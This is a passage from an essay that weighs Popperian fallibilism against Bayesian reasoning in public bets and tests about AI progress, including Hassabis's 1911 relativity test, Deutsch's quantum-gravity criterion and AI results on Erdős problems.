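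But sometimes several options survive criticism. If a company has to divide $1 billion between a larger model and research on new designs, criticism can rule out foolish splits without showing whether to spend $500 million or $700 million on the model. Some fallibilists suggest acting on whichever theory would do less damage if it were wrong. By that rule, a company should prefer a 50% chance of losing $100 million to a 1% chance of losing $1 billion, although the first costs five times as much on average. A company that faced such choices every year would want to consider the probabilities. Masrani accepts expected-value reasoning when the options are clear and there are many trials, so the disagreement is mostly about decisions people make only once.

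### Forecasts and prophecies

Popper gave a separate argument against long-range forecasts in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). The course of history depends heavily on what people discover, and nobody can know today what people will discover tomorrow, because then they would know it already. So nobody can predict the course of history by scientific methods. Deutsch calls such attempts prophecy, and dated forecasts of AI progress look like a clear case, since progress depends partly on ideas that researchers haven't had yet. Similarly, nobody could calculate the chance of a flush in a poker game where new kinds of cards kept turning up.

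A Bayesian can set aside some probability for "something else". Suppose a bystander gives 40% to "scale is enough", 40% to "a new design is needed", and 20% to theories that nobody has thought of. As before, success on an exam has a 70% chance under the first theory and a 30% chance under the second. Nobody knows its chance under an unknown theory. If that chance is 10%, success raises the probability of "scale is enough" to 67%, but if it is 90%, success raises it to only 48%. In both cases, the odds between the two named theories become 7 to 3. Popper's objection therefore seriously weakens the claim that a theory is probably true, but it has much less force against the claim that one theory did better than another.

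Popper's argument also applies more to the content of a discovery than to its timing. The editor of a physics journal can predict that researchers will submit papers next year without knowing what will be in them. Christiano and Yudkowsky likewise didn't need to know how a program would win Olympiad gold to estimate how likely it was. The record of such forecasts is mixed. The median forecast for the medal moved from 2043 to 2026 in three years, as one might expect if such forecasts were prophecy, but forecasters were mostly right about a single year's progress on five benchmarks. Popper would have pointed out that a trend isn't a law, since the computing power used in the largest training runs keeps doubling only while companies keep paying for it.

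Fallibilists who reject dated forecasts of AGI sometimes add that it will be much harder to build than most people believe. This claim is also a forecast about future knowledge, so it is hard to reconcile with their argument.

### Winning with a false theory, losing with a good one

The Athenian who believed in Demeter won bets with a false theory, and the same could happen in AI. Someone who thought AI companies secretly pay mathematicians to write their models' proofs could have predicted Olympiad gold in 2025 with complete confidence. By Christiano's scoring, this person would have beaten his 8% forecast by 3.6 bits, while Yudkowsky beat it by only one. The reason to reject the conspiracy theory would not come from the bet. A Bayesian would give the theory a tiny probability from the start, perhaps because too many people would have to keep the secret, and a fallibilist would treat the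 same reason as a criticism and reject the theory.

Someone who bets on a good theory can also lose. In 1911 Albert Einstein predicted that the Sun's gravity would bend passing starlight by 0.83 seconds of arc (a second of arc is 1/3,600 of a degree). A German expedition went to Crimea to measure the effect during the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians arrested its leader. An accurate measurement would have contradicted Einstein's figure, which was about half the true one because he had not yet worked out that space itself is curved. Somebody who bet on his figure would have lost, although Einstein was much closer to the truth than anyone who expected no bending.

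Philosophers call the general difficulty the Duhem–Quine problem, after the physicist Pierre Duhem and the philosopher W. V. Quine. Nobody can test a theory on its own, because every prediction also needs auxiliary assumptions, and a failed prediction shows only that the theory or at least one of the assumptions is wrong. By the 1840s, astronomers knew that Uranus strayed from the path that Newton's theory predicted. Some of them rejected the assumption that there were no more planets, calculated where another one should be, and found Neptune in 1846. When Mercury strayed too, they tried the same solution and named the missing planet Vulcan, but it did not exist. Einstein showed in 1915 that this time the error was in Newton's theory.

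Popper accepted a rescue if it made the theory easier to test, as the Neptune proposal did by giving astronomers a specific place to look, but he rejected rescues that only protected the theory. *The Theory of Anything*, a podcast that often discusses Popper, presents this as one of his least appreciated ideas, because we are all tempted to rescue our ideas by making them vaguer. If a believer in scale loses a bet and blames a budget cut, they should be willing to predict what a larger model will do. Replying instead that the company used the wrong kind of scale only makes the theory vaguer.

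Bayesians can divide the blame by calculation. Suppose a believer gives "scale is enough" an 80% chance and, independently, gives a 60% chance to the assumption that a company will train a much larger model. Success is certain if both are true and has a 50% chance otherwise. This is how a failure would affect the believer and a skeptic who differs only in the starting probability for the theory:

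| | "Scale is enough", before and after a failure | "The company trains a larger model", before and after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Believer | 80% → 62% | 60% → 23% |
| Skeptic | 20% → 9% | 60% → 55% |

The believer mostly blames the company and the skeptic mostly blames the theory, and both have followed the rules of probability. They could avoid much of this argument by finding out separately whether the company trained the larger model. They could also agree to call off the bet if it didn't.

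### When a bet is a severe test

In 1919 British astronomers made the measurement that the war had prevented, of how much the sun bends starlight. Einstein's finished theory predicted 1.75 seconds of arc and Newton's, on the usual reading, about half as much, so each theory ruled out the other's figure. The main results, from Brazil and Príncipe, were 1.98 and 1.61. Popper admired Einstein for risking refutation. He contrasted Einstein's theory with Alfred Adler's psychology, which he thought could use feelings of inferiority to explain both a man who drowns a child and a man who dies trying to save one.

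Even this test required someone to decide which measurements to count. A second telescope in Brazil gave about 0.9, close to Newton's figure, but the astronomers set that result aside because they thought the Sun's heat had distorted the instrument. They were probably right, since a new measurement of the same photographs in 1979 came out much closer to Einstein's figure. But if they had bet on the outcome, the losers would have disputed the decision to exclude those photographs.

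A bet on AI could work as a Popperian test if each bettor named in advance a result that would contradict their theory. People who hold neither theory should also find the result hard to predict, since otherwise the bet would test very little. The bettors would need to list their auxiliary assumptions and agree on how to check them. Paying $100 doesn't refute a theory, so the loser would also have to give up or change theirs.

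Few public bets come close to this. Christiano gave Olympiad gold an 8% chance, so his theory did not rule it out, and Alexander and Marcus could each explain any picture an image generator produced. Vitor's motive was very Popperian, however, because he wanted to state his intuition in a form that could turn out false. Written terms can't prevent excuses, but they make excuses easier to spot. Anyone who read the terms of the image bet could tell in 2022 that Alexander had replaced the people with robots.

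Bayesians and fallibilists should mostly want the same bets. Suppose one theory gives a result a 1% chance and its rival gives it 50%. If the result occurs, a Bayesian would count it as 5.6 bits of evidence for the rival, and Popper would treat it as nearly a refutation of the first theory. They disagree about what to conclude if the result doesn't occur. A Bayesian would count that as about one bit of evidence for the first theory, while Popper would say only that the theory had survived the test.

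### Quantum gravity and the year 1911

Some people conclude from this philosophy that a machine that only finds patterns in data can't create explanatory knowledge, however large the machine is, because such knowledge grows when somebody guesses an explanation. *AI and Philosophy of Science*, a talk from 2025, argues that almost everybody in AI misunderstands where new explanations come from and assumes that some kind of Bayesian reasoning will produce them. In *LLMs can't jump*, Zahavy (2026), who works at Google DeepMind, makes the related argument that AI has mastered pattern-finding and is quickly mastering formal proof, but lacks a mechanism for abduction, the invention of a hypothesis that would explain something. The main example is general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, which he reached with very little data.

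Fallibilists who say this ought to name a result that would change their minds, and Deutsch has done so. On September 24, 2025, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, was on stage in Berlin with the publisher Mathias Döpfner. Telecom Live's *Would that be enough to convince you* recounts that Döpfner brought in Deutsch live from Oxford. Altman asked Deutsch to imagine that a future "GPT-8" had figured out quantum gravity, the unsolved problem of reconciling gravity with quantum physics. As Windows Central's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says GPT-8 will be true AGI* words it, the model could also tell the story of how it did this and why it chose that problem. Asked whether that would make the model a general intelligence, Deutsch replied, "I think it would, yes," according to SlashGear's *OpenAI CEO Questions Whether This Is The Ultimate Test For True AGI*.

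The story is an essential part of Deutsch's test. In a later statement quoted in The Decoder's *Physicist David Deutsch argues that true general intelligence starts with having your own story*, he said that human thinking is primarily about choosing motivations and that science begins with seeing a problem. A model that solved quantum gravity because a company told it to would pass only part of the test.

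Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has proposed a test with a known answer. According to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*, he would train an AI only on what people knew up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Observer's *DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis Warns AGI Remains Years Away Despite A.I. Breakthroughs* (2026) quotes him as saying that the ability to form the right questions and hypotheses separates "great scientists from good scientists". In *Demis Hassabis on the link between AI for art and AI for science*, Albergotti (2026) thought the models of June 2026 would probably fail the test.

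The two tests have opposite weaknesses as bets. In the 1911 test, a judge could compare an AI's equations with Einstein's, but physicists have no agreed theory of quantum gravity to compare an answer with, and might argue for decades about whether a model had found it. But no model can have memorized a solution that nobody knows, while in the 1911 test a single footnote written after 1911 might give the answer away if it were in the training data. The person running that test also knows the answer, and could unconsciously give hints or pick the best of a thousand attempts.

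Hassabis's choice of year makes his test easier than it sounds. By 1911 Einstein had already published his central guess that gravity and acceleration have the same effects locally. The training data could also include Mercury's unexplained motion and much of the mathematics of curved spaces. A model would still have to find the equations, which took Einstein four more years, but it could start from his guess. A cutoff of 1906 would exclude that guess but still include his special theory of relativity.

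A failure would be hard to interpret because there isn't much old text to train on. AI Productivity's *Can an LLM Trained Only on Pre-1900 Text Rediscover Modern Physics?* describes an experiment by Michael Hla, who trained a model with 3.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on about 22 billion tokens (pieces of words) from before 1900. Estimates put GPT-4 at more than a trillion parameters. If a small model fails, a believer in scale could be right to blame its size or the shortage of old books.

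Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, in *AInstein*, avoid the shortage by rewriting landmark discoveries as puzzles without the technical terms and giving them to ordinary language models. But those models may have read about the discoveries, so contamination is still possible. Benrimoh, Harel and colleagues (2026), in *The Einstein Test*, propose asking AI to rediscover other breakthroughs as well, such as evolution and quantum mechanics, which would make one lucky guess less important.

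Suppose a believer in scale gives a particular attempt at the 1911 test a 20% chance of success and someone who agrees with Zahavy gives it 1%. Success would favor the believer by 20 to 1, or 4.3 bits, while failure would favor the other side by only 0.3 bits. Like Deutsch's test, the 1911 test could nearly refute the claim that present systems can't invent explanations, but could give it little support.

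### What AI had discovered by late 2026

No AI system seems to have passed either test by December 2026. The best evidence comes from mathematics, and it already counts against the broadest version of the claim, that AI creates no new knowledge at all. In response to the unit-distance result in May, the podcaster Liron Shapira challenged Deutsch to a game of "Is It New Knowledge?" Shapira had already debated the issue with Brett Hall, who defends Deutsch's views.

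Erdős conjectured that the largest possible number of unit distances among n points grows only very slightly faster than n. OpenAI's model disproved this by showing that, for infinitely many values of n, the number is at least n¹⁺ᵟ, where δ is a fixed number greater than zero. Deutsch counts the information that evolution has built up in genes as knowledge, although genes understand nothing, so it is hard to see how he could deny that a correct theorem that surprised the experts is knowledge too.

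It is less clear whether the model created an explanation. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's work on mathematics, told Scientific American that it "did not invent something fundamentally new". The model used old tools, although nobody seems to have applied them to this problem before. Several experts thought that a proof of Erdős's conjecture would have been much richer than a counterexample, because such proofs usually require new insights. These points give Zahavy some support. But Einstein also relied on old tools, including a geometry of curved spaces from the 1850s, and much of his achievement was guessing that they applied to gravity.

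Deutsch's point about choosing problems has held up better. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) reported in August that AI's greatest mathematical successes had come from questions Erdős posed. The Navier–Stokes and Riemann problems, which followed in the autumn, were also famous long before any model worked on them.

But this pattern may reflect the companies' choices more than their models' abilities, because a company that wants to impress mathematicians will give its model problems that mathematicians already care about. In a fairer test, a model would propose its own research questions, and experts would rate them alongside questions from mathematicians without knowing which were which. Someone who thinks present systems can't choose worthwhile problems could say in advance how high the model's questions would have to rank to change their mind,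 and bet that they won't rank that high.
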